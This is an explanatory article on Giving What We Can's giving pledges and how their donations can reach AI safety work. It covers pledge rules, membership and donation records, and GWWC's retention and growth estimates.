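# Giving What We Can and other pledge communities as donors to AI safety

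## The giving pledges and how their money can reach AI safety

Giving What We Can (GWWC) is a charity that asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income, usually until they retire, to the organisations they think help others most. It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways of doing good. Some pledgers give part of their money to AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. Nobody keeps a complete record of these donations. How much GWWC knows about them depends on which gifts count towards the pledge and whether they appear in its records.

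### From global poverty to any cause

Giving What We Can (GWWC) says that Toby Ord and William MacAskill, both philosophers at Oxford, launched it in 2009 with Ord's wife, Bernadette Young, who was then training as a doctor. In the first year 64 people joined, and GWWC put their promised gifts at $21 million. Volunteers ran the organisation until it hired full-time staff in summer 2012.

The early GWWC pledge was only about poverty. *GWWC Pledge History* (2023), a blog post, compares archived copies of the text. In the oldest of them, from July 2011, signers promised money to whichever organisations could best use it "to fight poverty in developing countries". In the first half of 2014, GWWC broadened this to helping people in developing countries, "now and in the years to come". The post interprets this wording as already allowing gifts to work on existential risk (threats that could wipe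 out humanity or permanently ruin its future), as long as the donor thought the benefit to people in developing countries was enough by itself to justify the gift. Around the end of 2014, GWWC removed the reference to developing countries, so pledgers could give to improve anyone's life, in any cause.

That last change was controversial. In *Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?*, Hutchinson (2014) set out the organisation's case that effective altruists who cared about different causes needed one commitment they could all sign, and that a member whose focus shifted from poverty to animal welfare should not have to leave. She expected the change to make little difference to people focused on the long-term future, since the pledge already covered future people and some members already thought that averting catastrophes was the best way to help. GWWC would continue to evaluate only poverty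 charities.

One commenter replied that nearly all morally serious people respect the fight against extreme poverty, whereas existential risk has much weaker standing with the public, so the change would reduce the credibility GWWC had built up. Another noticed that several people were offering to sign the new version without changing their giving, and argued that their signatures would have little effect on donations. The second objection is more awkward for AI safety, because a pledge from someone who would have funded the field anyway brings it no extra money.

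GWWC's recommendations have widened over time. In 2014 the vast majority of members' donations went to global health and development, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* (2022), and since then GWWC has added animal welfare and safeguarding the long-term future. It now groups AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war under global catastrophic risks. It does not tell donors which cause to prefer. Adams (2024), writing as GWWC's head of marketing in *Ask Giving What We Can anything, all week*, explained that GWWC thinks the answer depends heavily on a donor's values.

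For years GWWC was a project inside larger effective altruism charities, most recently the Effective Ventures Foundation. It became a separate legal entity in August 2024, when it announced new charities in Britain and the United States (Giving What We Can, 2024).

### Four promises

The main pledge is the 10% Pledge, whose signers choose a start date, an end date (usually retirement) and an amount of at least 10% of income. They promise to give that amount to "whichever organisations can most effectively use it to improve the lives of others". Giving What We Can (2024) considers 1% of spending money enough for students and people without work until they have an income. Since late 2023, people with large assets have also been able to sign a Wealth Pledge. Its best-known early signer, TED head Chris Anderson, gives the higher of 10% of his income or 2.5% of his net worth each year (Giving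 What We Can, *Head of TED Chris Anderson signs new "Wealth Pledge"*). By September 2026, Giving What We Can's *The 🔸10% Pledge* listed 11,222 signers.

The 10% Pledge is a lifetime obligation, though many people think it is a yearly one. Ten percent a year is a rule of thumb, and Giving What We Can accepts that a pledger may skip a year after large medical bills or a house purchase and catch up later. Some Americans save up two or three years of gifts and make them together because the tax deduction is then worth more. A year with no recorded donations is therefore weak evidence that someone has broken the pledge.

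The Trial Pledge lets people choose a share of their income to give, starting at 1%, and a term of six months to five years, according to Giving What We Can's *What are the different giving pledge options?*. The pledge lapses at the end of the term unless the pledger renews it, and some people repeatedly renew a 10% Trial Pledge instead of taking the lifetime pledge.

Signers of the Further Pledge set a living allowance and give away everything they earn above it. Giving What We Can's *The Further Pledge* gives the example of a pledger who chooses an allowance of $20,000 a year and adds $5,000 for costs outside it, such as supporting children or paying off old debts. To take home $25,000, the pledger must earn $30,000 before tax. All earnings above $30,000 go to charity, and the threshold rises with inflation. On a salary of $80,000, the pledger would give $50,000 a year. Only 22 people are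 listed under this pledge.

Giving What We Can's *Take a Company Pledge* also provides a pledge for companies, in which an authorised person promises to give a stated share of the company's net profits, normally at least 10%, to the same kind of organisation as in the individual pledge.

None of these promises is legally binding. *Pledge Information*, from EA Funds, a grantmaker in the same movement, describes the 10% Pledge as "enforced solely by your own conscience". Giving What We Can's *How permanent is a giving pledge?* compares the commitment to marriage, but accepts that people may withdraw if keeping the promise would cause real hardship or if breaking it would let them do more good. Its example of the second case is someone who needs all their savings to found a nonprofit. An AI safety researcher starting a new organisation could withdraw for the same reason while putting more into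 the field than before.

### What counts as a pledge donation

Pledgers choose the recipient, and GWWC does not have to approve it first. A gift to an AI safety group counts if the pledger sincerely believes the group is among the most effective places for the money. The recipient need not be a registered charity. Giving What We Can's *What organisations or charities ‘count’ towards a giving pledge?* accepts organisations that are still registering, lobbying groups, and individuals with a promising project, such as a piece of research. Gifts made for personal reasons, such as to a friend's fundraiser, fall outside the spirit of the pledge. The rule does not mention for-profit companies, although some AI safety work happens inside them. A gift to such a company might fit the word "organisations", but buying its shares would be hard to describe as giving.

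Giving What We Can also lets members pay into a donor-advised fund or a charitable trust and pass the money on in a later year (*How often should members donate?*). A donor-advised fund is an account into which a donor pays money irrevocably, usually for an immediate tax deduction, and from which the donor later recommends grants.

Giving What We Can's *Does volunteering count towards my giving pledge?* limits the pledge to money that donors give themselves, so work does not count, however much the worker gives up to do it. The same principle excludes an employer's matching gift, as the forum post *How to count matched donations for GWWC pledge* notes. A person who leaves a well-paid job for a nonprofit still owes the full percentage of the new salary, according to Giving What We Can's *How does working at a nonprofit or charity change my pledge?*.

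There is a narrow exception for salary that someone actively gives up, which Luke Moore, a colleague of Adams, offered as guidance and not as a formal position. The employee must believe that the money does at least as much good at their own nonprofit as it would anywhere else. They must also have a real claim to it, as when their contract sets a salary of X and they tell the employer to pay only 90% of X, but could reverse that instruction at any time. Being confident that they could have negotiated more is not enough, and neither is having turned down a better offer elsewhere. One reader objected that somebody who takes a job at half the pay for its impact has in effect given away the other half. Moore answered that the pledge concerns income people receive or could receive in their present role, and that counting hypothetical salaries would make the calculations unmanageable. His approach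 is sensible bookkeeping, but it leaves out what may be a large contribution to AI safety, where some people could earn far more in industry.

### Following one pledger's money

Giving What We Can generally measures a pledger's income before tax when the gift is tax-deductible and after tax when it is not. Ruth, a hypothetical pledger in the United States, earns $80,000 before tax and takes home $62,000. She owes $8,000 a year if she gives to registered charities and $6,200 if she gives to people or groups that bring her no deduction.

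A pledger can fund AI work in three main ways. She can choose an organisation or researcher herself. She can give to a specialist fund, whose staff pick the grants. The best known was the Long-Term Future Fund, which focused mostly on AI risk, until the Transformative AI Fund replaced it in 2026. Or she can leave the choice to GWWC by giving to the Risks and Resilience Fund, its default option for catastrophic risks, which it opened in November 2023.

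Whether GWWC learns of the gift depends mostly on how she pays. Donations through its website, which carries only charities that meet GWWC's criteria, automatically appear on her pledge dashboard, her personal giving record. Other donations appear only if she enters them by hand, and GWWC's *Can I report donations to any charity using the Pledge Dashboard?* says that reporting is optional.

| What Ruth does | Counts towards the pledge? | Appears in GWWC's data? |
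|---|---|---|
| Gives $8,000 to an AI safety charity on GWWC's platform | Yes | Automatically, under the charity's name |
| Sends $8,000 straight to the same charity | Yes | Only if she logs it |
| Gives $6,200 to an independent AI safety researcher | Yes | Only if she logs it |
| Gives $8,000 to a specialist AI fund on the platform | Yes | Automatically, under the fund's name |
| Gives $8,000 to the Risks and Resilience Fund on the platform | Yes | Automatically, under a fund that covers several risks |
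| Pays $24,000 into a donor-advised fund, to cover three years | Yes | Only if she logs it, perhaps years before AI work gets any of it |
| Leaves a $140,000 job for her present one at an AI safety nonprofit | No | No |

Gifts to individuals, lobbying groups and very new organisations are the most likely to be missing from GWWC's records, because they cannot easily pass through the platform. If AI safety donors favour such recipients more than malaria donors do, the records will understate AI safety's share of donations as well as the total.

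Gifts to funds create the opposite problem, because the data include the dollars but not what the fund spends them on. If the Risks and Resilience Fund spent half its money on AI safety in a given year, $4,000 of Ruth's $8,000 would go to AI safety, but only the fund's own grant records could show it. Donor-advised funds also make it harder to tell when a gift was made. Giving What We Can has made it easier to give from a donor-advised fund on its platform, so if Ruth logs the $24,000 when she pays it into her donor-advised fund and later grants it through the platform, the same money could enter the data twice.

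Tax rules can also obscure which cause a donor meant to support. One questioner in Adams's thread pointed out that Australian donors face limits on giving to some causes, including existential risk, and asked about donation swaps. In a swap, two donors in different countries each give to the other's preferred charity, so that both get a deduction. Adams knew of people who arrange swaps informally. An Australian who swaps with Ruth might log a gift to a malaria charity while Ruth funds AI safety research in exchange.

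In its annual review, GWWC asks members for their donations and income, but those who would rather not share the figures can just confirm that they kept the pledge. A pledger can therefore give the full amount and tell GWWC so without adding to its dollar totals. Even for members who report everything, the share of income depends on a salary they enter themselves, as Giving What We Can's *How do I view my pledge progress/report donations on my Pledge Dashboard?* explains.

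### Four quantities

To estimate what the pledges do for AI safety in a year, one needs the number of pledgers, the average amount they give, the share of that money that goes to AI risk, and the share that they would not have given without the pledge. Multiplied together:

*AI safety money due to the pledge = pledgers × average gift × share to AI risk × share caused by the pledge*

The amount pledged cannot be used as a measure of the amount donated. In 2022 the University of Oxford reported total pledges of $2.5 billion and total donations of a little over $250 million. It also listed Sam Bankman-Fried, with a fortune of around $20 billion, among the notable pledgers. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed eight months later.

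The pledge's effect is easy to calculate for Ruth. Suppose she gives $8,000 to the Risks and Resilience Fund, would have given it $6,000 without the pledge, and half of any gift to the fund reaches AI work. The pledge then caused $2,000 of her giving, a quarter of the total, and $1,000 of that went to AI safety.

For a whole community, multiplying total giving by the share that goes to AI safety and the share the pledge caused can mislead, because the two shares may be linked. Suppose nine pledgers each give $5,000 to malaria charities and would otherwise have given nothing, while a tenth gives $45,000 to AI safety and would have done so anyway. Half the money goes to AI safety and the pledge caused half the giving, so the formula credits the pledge with $22,500 for AI safety, when the true figure is zero.

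## Membership registers: how many people have pledged

By mid-November 2026, 11,476 people had pledged to give at least 10% of their income for life, according to the live counter on Giving What We Can's web page *A powerful community of effective givers*. Another 1,819 people were partway through a Trial Pledge, and 5,694 had finished one. Giving What We Can had counted 11,028 lifetime members in June, so lifetime membership grew by roughly 90 people a month.

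The counter includes signers of both the 10% Pledge and the Further Pledge. The Further Pledge had only 22 signers when Giving What We Can last counted them in August 2026, so it barely affects the total.

### New pledges by year

The table below comes from data that Giving What We Can published with its evaluation of its work in 2023 and 2024. It groups pledges by the year they start.

| Start year | 10% Pledges | Trial Pledges |
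|---|---|---|
| 2009–2013 | 387 | no figure |
| 2014 | 399 | 125 |
| 2015 | 687 | 292 |
| 2016 | 979 | 506 |
| 2017 | 920 | 377 |
| 2018 | 618 | 383 |
| 2019 | 533 | 335 |
| 2020 | 1,043 | 783 |
| 2021 | 1,231 | 998 |
| 2022 | 1,520 | 978 |
| 2023 | 584 | 481 |
| 2024 | 790 | 781 |

GWWC also counts pledges by creation date, which can differ from the start date because signers choose when their pledge begins. Someone who signs in December 2024 and starts in January 2025 is a 2024 pledger by creation date and a 2025 pledger by start date. GWWC's database has 1,450 new 10% Pledges created in 2023 and 2024, but only 1,374 that start in those years. The count by start date can also exceed the number of people who had joined by then. The table's first row includes 33 pledges that start in 2009, although Giving What We Can puts the founding group at 23. The other ten people may have joined in the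 last weeks of that year, or signed later and backdated their pledges.

The recent recovery looks weaker when pledges are counted by start date. Giving What We Can's *What we achieved together* reports about 600 new pledgers in 2023 and almost 900 in 2024, and gives the increase as more than 50%. By start date, the increase is 35%. For 2025, GWWC has given only the number of new signatures, 1,080, which its *2025 Impact evaluation* describes as 24% growth.

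### The peaks and the fall in 2023

The number of pledges starting each year more than tripled in 2014, reached a first peak in 2016, and then fell by almost half, to 533 in 2019. GWWC opened the pledge to every cause around the end of 2014, which was too late to explain that year's jump but may have raised the numbers in 2015 and 2016.

GWWC's best-known recruiter during the rise that followed was Sam Harris, who hosts the podcast *Making Sense*. The University of Oxford reported that he took the pledge in September 2020 and introduced many of his listeners to the organisation. The timing of GWWC's growth is consistent with his influence. May (2020), in *Over 5,000 people commit to Giving What We Can pledge*, put membership just above 5,000 at the end of that September. Four months later it was 5,718, according to Giving What We Can's *Welcome to our 978 new giving pledges* (2021), a gain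 of about 700 and more than in all of 2019. But GWWC had also run its biggest pledge campaign up to then in December and January, which brought in 513 lifetime pledgers and 465 trial pledgers. Some of the 513 were presumably Harris's listeners, and the podcast's effect cannot be separated from the campaign's using these totals. Neither is a good explanation for 2022, the highest year, which began eleven months after the campaign ended.

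The number of pledges starting each year then fell by 62%. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, gives two partial reasons: effective altruism as a whole was growing more slowly, and GWWC did not focus on winning new pledges until early 2024. The timing supports the first reason, since 2023 was the first full year after the collapse of Bankman-Fried's FTX. Annual totals cannot show how much of the fall came from FTX, though, and recruitment had also nearly halved between 2016 and 2019, before the collapse.

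The second reason is weaker, because GWWC had no such focus on pledges in 2022 either, when it set its record. The lack of one can explain a slow recovery in 2023 but not the drop. A shortage of money was not the problem, since Whitfield puts GWWC's average costs at about $760,000 a year in 2020–2022 and $2.0 million a year in 2023–2024, in 2024 dollars, although part of the increase paid for its separation from Effective Ventures. In a comment on *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (Whitfield, 2026), Whitfield agreed that spending per new pledge had risen since 2020–2022, when costs were unusually low.

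In 2024, the largest source of new pledges that GWWC could identify was referrals from friends and family. In 2025, about 30% of new pledges came from partnerships and from booths at the effective altruism conferences EA Global and EAGx, according to Giving What We Can's *Strengthening foundations & accelerating growth* (2026). People who stop at those booths have probably already heard the case for working on AI risk and may already fund it. Recruiting there could therefore raise the share of pledge money that goes to AI safety but lower the share that donors would not have given without the pledge.

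### Who signs

People who take the 10% Pledge tend to be young, with an average age at signing of 28.9 among those for whom GWWC has a plausible age. For pledges that started in 2023 or 2024, the average is 29.9 and the median 27.2, so many of these pledgers have most of their earning years ahead. Pledgers were youngest from 2013 to 2016, when the yearly median was between 23.7 and 24.5. Trial pledgers are slightly older, at 30.8 on average.

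The pledgers lived in 87 countries in September 2020 and in 122 by November 2026, but these totals don't show how many live in each country. GWWC concentrates its events and media work on the United States and Britain.

Data on pledgers' occupations would be more useful for estimating donations to AI safety, because people who work in AI may be more likely to fund work on its risks and some of them earn very high salaries. GWWC's tables sort pledgers by age and start year but not by job or employer. May mentions a range of professions without giving numbers. The list of members is public, so someone could match names to employers, but this would be slow and would miss anyone who pledges anonymously.

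Giving What We Can's *August News* (2025) offers a little evidence on motives. It quotes six people who had signed a pledge the month before. They wrote about extreme poverty, cuts to American foreign aid, a pay rise that made no difference to the signer's life, and how cheaply a donor can save lives. None mentioned AI, but GWWC chose its favourite answers, so they don't show what the other signers care about.

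### From trial to lifetime pledge

GWWC had slightly fewer trial pledgers at the end of 2024 than two years before, because about 1,259 people began a Trial Pledge over that period while 1,325 trials ended. New Trial Pledges then rose 43% in 2025, and the number of active trials rose from 1,533 in June 2026 to 1,819 in mid-November.

GWWC matched 490 of the 4,892 Trial Pledges that started between 2014 and 2023 and ended before 2025, or 10.0%, to people who now hold a lifetime 10% Pledge. Counting only 10% Pledges made within a year of the trial's end, the figure is 352, or 7.2%. The rate has varied between 7% and 12% depending on the year the trial began, with no clear trend.

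These are rates per trial, and some people take several. Someone who completes three trials and then signs for life can count as three trials but only one conversion, so Whitfield expects the rate per person to be modestly higher. GWWC's code also has a smaller flaw that inflates the rate. It removes repeated names only within each start year, so a person whose trials began in 2018 and 2020 counts as two conversions.

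Even a correct rate would not show how many people signed for life because of a trial. Vasco Grilo, who has published his own analyses of GWWC's data, commented under Whitfield (2025), *GWWC's 2023–2024 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, that many of those who signed after a trial might have taken the 10% Pledge anyway, only slightly later. Whitfield agreed that GWWC does not know how many would have. Trials can have contributed at most 490 of the 9,691 10% Pledges that had started by the end of 2024, a fairly small share of about 5%.

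### Why almost nobody leaves the list

People made 1,450 new 10% Pledges in 2023 and 2024, and 103 pledges ended. With around 9,000 people on the list, about 0.6% left each year. This rate may overstate resignations because GWWC's code counts every pledge with an end date in those two years, which would include people who reached their chosen retirement date.

Of the 270 10% Pledges in GWWC's data that started between 2009 and 2012, at least 260 were still active when GWWC ran its analysis for the 2025 report. "Active" means only that the pledge has not ended, and many of these pledgers may no longer be giving. GWWC's *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* found that, across the whole membership, only about 30% of pledgers are recording donations five years after they start. Pledgers who want to leave have to send in a resignation form, and those who have lost interest have little reason to do so.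 The public list also keeps members who have died, such as Peter Eckersley, its eighth signer, who is listed with the year of his death, 2022.

In June 2025, GWWC's website described 9,840 lifetime members "pledging" at least 10% as part of a "strong giving community". Grilo suspected that most readers would wrongly conclude that nearly all of them were keeping the pledge, and he suggested stating only that 9,840 people had pledged. Whitfield replied that the sentence was accurate because it gave the number of people who had taken a pledge, not the number fulfilling it, for which GWWC had no reliable estimate.

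Whitfield's answer is a fair reading of that sentence, but it does not cover the wording on GWWC's 10% Pledge page. In August 2026 the page invited visitors to join 11,153 individuals "who are living up to their values", and the membership list contains no evidence that they are.

GWWC's count can also fall when people leave the list but keep giving. Another commenter in the same discussion, Ramiro, had pledged in 2018 and now wanted to cancel, out of concern that GWWC was taking too much credit for members' donations. Ramiro planned to keep giving at least 10% and to track it in a private spreadsheet. Whitfield supplied the link to the resignation form.

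### One million pledgers

GWWC wants one million pledgers giving $3 billion a year, and believes it is on course to reach that goal by 2040. Its nearer targets are about 1,500 new 10% Pledges in 2026 and more than 20,000 pledgers by the end of 2028.

The 2026 target would roughly equal the 2022 record, and GWWC will probably miss it. The list had 9,840 pledges in early June 2025, and about 700 more people signed by the end of that year, so it started 2026 near 10,500. By mid-November it had grown by a little under 1,000. GWWC would need about 500 more pledges in the last six weeks of the year. The end of the year is a good time for recruiting, but GWWC's record December, in 2020, brought 261 pledges.

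Giving What We Can (GWWC) has been too optimistic about its growth before. In late 2024, it hoped to reach 10,000 pledgers within a couple of months. It had counted 9,226 that October, and at the pace of 2024 the remaining 774 would take about ten months. GWWC passed 10,000 in August 2025, almost exactly on that schedule.

To get from 11,476 pledgers in November 2026 to one million at the end of 2040, about 14.1 years later, the list must grow each year by a rate *g* such that

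*11,476 × (1 + g)^14.1 = 1,000,000*

which gives *g* ≈ 37%. The list would have to double every two years and three months or so. Since October 2024 it has grown by about 11% a year, and at that rate it would reach one million in the late 2060s.

GWWC plans for the number of new pledges to rise by 40% a year. Max Klijnstra, its Chief Growth Officer, clarified this in a reply to Grilo under Giving What We Can's *GWWC's 2026 strategy* (2026), after Grilo had taken the 40% to mean growth in total membership. Klijnstra added that the total would eventually grow at nearly the same rate if new pledges kept up that pace. That would happen too late to meet the target of one million members by the end of 2040. Starting from 1,080 new pledges in 2025, 40% annual growth produces about 168,000 new pledges in 2040 and a total membership of just under 600,000, even if nobody leaves. Membership would pass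 one million during 2042. To reach one million on time, new pledges would have to grow by about 46% a year for fifteen years. GWWC would also need to count trial pledgers to reach its 2028 target of 20,000, since 40% growth leads to about 17,000 lifetime members by then.

Recruitment in the past decade has not come close to this. In 2025, 1,080 people signed, only about 10% more than the 979 whose pledges started in 2016. The financial half of the goal requires less of each member, since $3 billion a year from one million pledgers is $3,000 each, or a tenth of a $30,000 income.

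## Donation records: how many pledgers keep giving, and how much

28% of the people whose 10% Pledge began between 2013 and 2018 recorded a donation in GWWC's donations database five years later. The database is the closest thing to a record of who gives after signing, but it omits donations that pledgers don't report and probably includes some that weren't made.

### How a gift gets into the database

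GWWC can verify gifts made through its platform, but not those that pledgers log themselves. According to Whitfield, the least reliable entries are recurring reports. A pledger who gives $100 a month to the same charity can enter the gift once, and the system repeats it every month. Before 2025, it did so until the pledger cancelled the entry, even if the payments had stopped years earlier. GWWC found gifts in its 2023–2024 data to programmes that no longer existed, and suspected that forgotten recurring reports were the reason. It also moved its records to a new system in 2018 and isn't sure that the recurring reports transferred correctly. Recurring reports made up about a fifth of the pledge donations recorded for 2023–2024. GWWC now counts them only if the pledger has confirmed them in the past twelve months, but it had not applied that rule to the 2023–2024 figures.

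With those entries included, Giving What We Can counted $66.9 million (in 2024 dollars) in donations from the 10% Pledge and the Trial Pledge for 2023 and 2024 combined. Trial pledgers contribute little. Those who started a Trial Pledge in 2014 or later and completed it recorded an average of $2,205 each over the whole term, or about $11 million in total over a decade.

The $66.9 million leaves out four people who each give more than $1 million a year on average. GWWC excluded them because its evaluation measures the giving that GWWC caused, and the two donors of this size who answered its survey credited it with none of theirs. The exclusion is sensible for judging GWWC's own effect, but an estimate of how much pledgers give to AI safety should include all four, because any one of them could change the answer.

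In June 2025, Giving What We Can announced that its community had donated $80 million in 2024, whereas the $66.9 million averages about $33 million a year. The larger figure is a poor guide to what pledgers give because it includes people who have never pledged, one of whom gave about $10 million through the platform that year.

### Three groups of pledgers

GWWC's most useful table groups 10% pledgers by the year their pledge began and tracks each group's gifts from then on. Year 0 is the first twelve months of the pledge. The table leaves out the four largest donors and everyone who has resigned. Few people resign, so excluding those who did makes the groups look only slightly more persistent than they were.

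| Pledge began | Year of pledge | Share recording any gift | Mean gift, all pledgers | Mean gift, those recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (960 people) | 0 | 48% | $3,180 | $6,610 |
| | 1 | 35% | $2,990 | $8,560 |
| | 3 | 33% | $7,720 | $23,230 |
| | 5 | 30% | $3,130 | $10,500 |
| | 7 | 27% | $2,860 | $10,640 |
| 2018 (605 people) | 0 | 58% | $2,690 | $4,620 |
| | 1 | 41% | $2,720 | $6,640 |
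| | 3 | 31% | $5,060 | $16,470 |
| | 5 | 23% | $1,990 | $8,490 |
| 2020 (1,018 people) | 0 | 71% | $5,640 | $7,900 |
| | 1 | 51% | $4,720 | $9,320 |
| | 2 | 42% | $3,490 | $8,330 |
| | 3 | 37% | $3,260 | $8,910 |

The number of pledgers recording a gift drops most straight after the first year. In the 2016 group, 462 people recorded a gift in year 0 and 335 in year 1, a fall of 27%. The fall was between 27% and 31% in every group that started from 2016 to 2022, although the share recording a gift in year 0 varied from 46% to 71%. Pledgers who started in 2020 and 2021 were the most likely to record a gift at first, but then stopped at about the same rate as everyone else.

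GWWC's headline figure of about 30% after five years fits the groups that began from 2013 to 2016. The five-year figure was 28% for the 2017 group and 23% for the 2018 group, which is the most recent to reach five years and has the lowest figure.

These percentages don't show whether the same people gave each year, and people can resume giving after a gap. Of the 33 people whose pledges date from 2009, 11 recorded a gift in year 0 and 22 in year 2. The 30% who recorded a gift in year 5 may therefore include some who recorded nothing in year 4.

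In all three groups, the people who still record gifts give more on average than those who recorded gifts in year 0. One possible reason is that they earn more. Half of those who started in 2016 were under 25, and someone who gives a tenth of their salary gives more as it rises. But the average would also rise if people who gave little were the first to stop. If one pledger gives $2,000 a year and another gives $10,000, their mean gift is $6,000. If the first one stops, the mean among those recording rises to $10,000, although nobody is giving more. To separate the two effects, GWWC would have to follow the same people from year to year, but this table follows groups.

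The means are also sensitive to a few very large gifts. The 2016 group recorded about $7.4 million in year 3 and $2.9 million in year 4, though the number of people recording donations fell only from 319 to 297. The 2012 group's 97 members recorded an average of $77,530 each in year 9, more than three times the year 8 average and more than four times the year 10 average. GWWC's exclusion rule does not exclude such gifts because it uses a pledger's average over the whole pledge. Someone who has been a member for twelve years can give $10 million in a single year and still be in the data.

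### Who gives most of the money

In 2023, people whose 10% Pledge had begun by the end of 2022 recorded $28.5 million in donations, again excluding the four largest donors. Giving What We Can classed 18 of them as major pledgers, who gave $6.2 million, or 21.7% of the money, an average of about $343,000 each. Another 2,826 people gave the remaining $22.3 million, an average of about $7,900 each. Roughly 5,300 others recorded no donations that year.

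Giving was even more concentrated than that suggests. GWWC chose its major pledgers partly for what they had given over their whole pledge, so the 18 people who gave most in 2023 may have given more than $6.2 million. The largest pledge donor that year gave about $7 million, more than the 18 major pledgers combined, and was probably one of the four GWWC left out. If so, including that gift would raise the year's total by a quarter, and one pledger would account for about a fifth of the new total.

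Below the 18 major donors, the money is spread more widely. For one of its surveys, GWWC sorted ordinary pledge donors into five groups by size of gift, so that each group gave about the same total. Whitfield reports average gifts of $120,000 in the top group, then $43,000, $19,000, $9,700 and $3,200. At those averages, the top three groups would contain fewer than 400 people. Together with the major donors, they would have given about two thirds of the money GWWC recorded from this population of 8,100.

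According to Giving What We Can (GWWC), donors in the $10,000–100,000 bracket gave more in total in 2025 than donors in any other bracket. Someone giving exactly 10% of their income would have to earn between $100,000 and $1 million to be in that bracket. GWWC's first evaluation in this series, covering 2020–2022, found that giving was more concentrated, with less than 1% of donors, a few dozen people, accounting for half of all recorded donations. That count included people who had never pledged, so the two findings don't show that giving has become more equal.

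The number of pledgers who care about AI safety could therefore be a poor guide to how much money it gets. If one of the 18 major donors gave only to AI safety, their average gift would match the gifts of about 43 ordinary donors.

### Three evaluations of the same trend

GWWC has revised its view on whether the average pledger gives more or less as the years pass. Fewer pledgers record gifts each year, but those who do tend to give more, so the change in the average depends on which trend is stronger.

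Giving What We Can's evaluation of 2020–2022 found that larger gifts from pledgers who kept giving slightly outweighed the loss of those who stopped. Average recorded giving per pledger rose with the age of the pledge, even counting those with no recorded gift as giving zero. The organisation called this one of its most surprising findings and was not confident that it would recur in later evaluations. It still took the result as weak evidence for promoting the pledge to young people likely to earn a lot, because losing pledgers seemed to matter less than one might expect.

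One commenter on that evaluation pointed out that most people could be giving less over time, or stopping, while a small wealthy minority raised the average. Medians would help settle this, because a few huge gifts have little effect on them, but GWWC's table gives only means.

Whitfield's evaluation of 2023–2024 concluded the opposite, that average giving per pledger falls at first and then levels off. Whitfield had newer data but also changed the method. The evaluation treated the share of pledgers who record a gift and the size of their gifts as separate trends, and it dropped the groups that began from 2009 to 2012, which were small and erratic. Those early groups had provided much of the apparent growth. The 33 people in the 2009 group gave a mean of $5,770 each in year 0 and $31,180 in year 10, a rise that later groups have not come close to matching.

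Whitfield estimated the size of gifts using only people who had started between 2020 and 2023. Those who recorded any donations gave an average of $8,491 a year, with no clear upward trend, so the model kept that amount constant for the 35 years of a typical pledge. Average giving per pledger therefore falls as fewer people give.

Declines in the newer groups may help explain the reversal. Mean giving per pledger fell by 42% in three years in the 2020 group and by half in two years in the 2021 group, and the first evaluation could have included little of this data. The 2015, 2016 and 2017 groups all ended within about 15% of their starting means, which is not far from the first evaluation's result. However, the assumption that gifts stay level for 35 years rests on at most four years of data from the newer groups, and gifts grew in the older ones. Whitfield acknowledged this and assumed that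 any such growth would roughly cancel out a further fall in the number of people recording.

In its 2025 evaluation, Giving What We Can found that pledgers drop out faster than it had previously estimated, but that those who stay give more over time. These changes nearly offset each other, so its estimate of what a new pledger gives over a lifetime stayed at about $100,000.

The executive summary of that evaluation doesn't explain the faster attrition, but the new rule on recurring reports is a likely cause. Forgotten monthly entries made pledgers look like loyal donors for years, so deleting such entries would make attrition look faster even if nobody's behaviour had changed. In the previous evaluation, Whitfield had expected this, and a very preliminary analysis suggested that the rule could lower recorded lifetime donations by 20% or more. If the forgotten entries were mostly small, deleting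 them would also raise the average gift among the remaining donors. But the low figure for the 2018 group came from data collected before the rule, so some of the faster attrition may be real.

GWWC also found in 2025 that people who take a Trial Pledge before the 10% Pledge are much more likely to keep recording gifts than the average lifetime pledger. The trial may have helped them form a habit. It may also have screened out people who discovered that they couldn't afford to give or didn't want to, and the retention rates alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

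### Does the decline stop?

Most of the drop in giving happens in the first three years, but giving in later years matters more in the long run. Someone who signs at 30 and retires at 65 has three decades of giving left after year 5.

Jeff Kaufman, a member of the effective altruism community whose wife is a former president of Giving What We Can (GWWC), questioned whether the share of pledgers recording gifts levels off at about 30%, as GWWC had told him it seemed to. In the discussion under GWWC's evaluation of 2020–2022, he plotted its figures for each group of pledgers by start year and saw no plateau at that level. In the larger, more recent groups, the number still recording gifts was falling by perhaps 5% a year as the share approached 30%. When he ignored the first years of every pledge, the average loss was 2% a year, but he thought this too optimistic because it mostly excluded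 the recent groups. GWWC accepted that there was no clear plateau, but said its estimates did not depend on one because they used average giving per pledger.

Two years later, GWWC's estimates did depend on a plateau. Whitfield fitted this curve to the groups that began from 2013 to 2023:

*P(t) = c + (y₀ − c) × (1 − r)^t*

*P(t)* is the share of pledgers who record a gift in year *t*. It starts at *y₀* (59.4%) and falls towards a floor, *c* (27.8%). Each year the gap between the share and the floor shrinks by *r* (48%). The curve therefore gives 44% in year 1, 36% in year 2 and 29% in year 5, then stays just above 27.8% until retirement.

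The curve fits the pooled data well, but its floor, the level at which the model holds each group for the rest of its members' working lives, looks too high for individual groups. The latest figures for the 2014 to 2018 groups are already below it, at 26.4%, 26.7%, 26.9%, 25.7% and 23.5% respectively. Only the 2013 group, with 110 people, is above it, at 28.2%.

Repeating Kaufman's calculation with newer data from GWWC's table shows that the number of people recording gifts in the 2013 to 2017 groups fell by an average of 4% a year from year 5 onwards. Some of this decline may be temporary, because donors, especially large ones, often log their gifts long after making them, so the count for the most recent year may still rise. Without each group's last year, the decline is about 3% a year.

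A decline of a few per cent a year adds up over a career. If 28% of pledgers record a gift in year 5 and the number then falls by 4% a year, only about 8% will do so in year 35. At 3% a year, it would be about 11%. The model's figure for year 35 is almost 28%. Nobody has observed a large group of pledgers for anything like that long, and the decline could still slow down. GWWC says it hopes to publish predictions for new groups of pledgers and compare them with actual donations, which would be a better test than fitting another curve to past data.

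The finding for 2025, that attrition is faster than GWWC had thought, is on Kaufman's side. It does not show where the decline ends.

### Recording a gift and keeping the pledge

GWWC's tables show whether a pledger recorded a gift, but not whether they gave anything or whether they gave the promised share of their income, so none of these percentages is a fulfilment rate.

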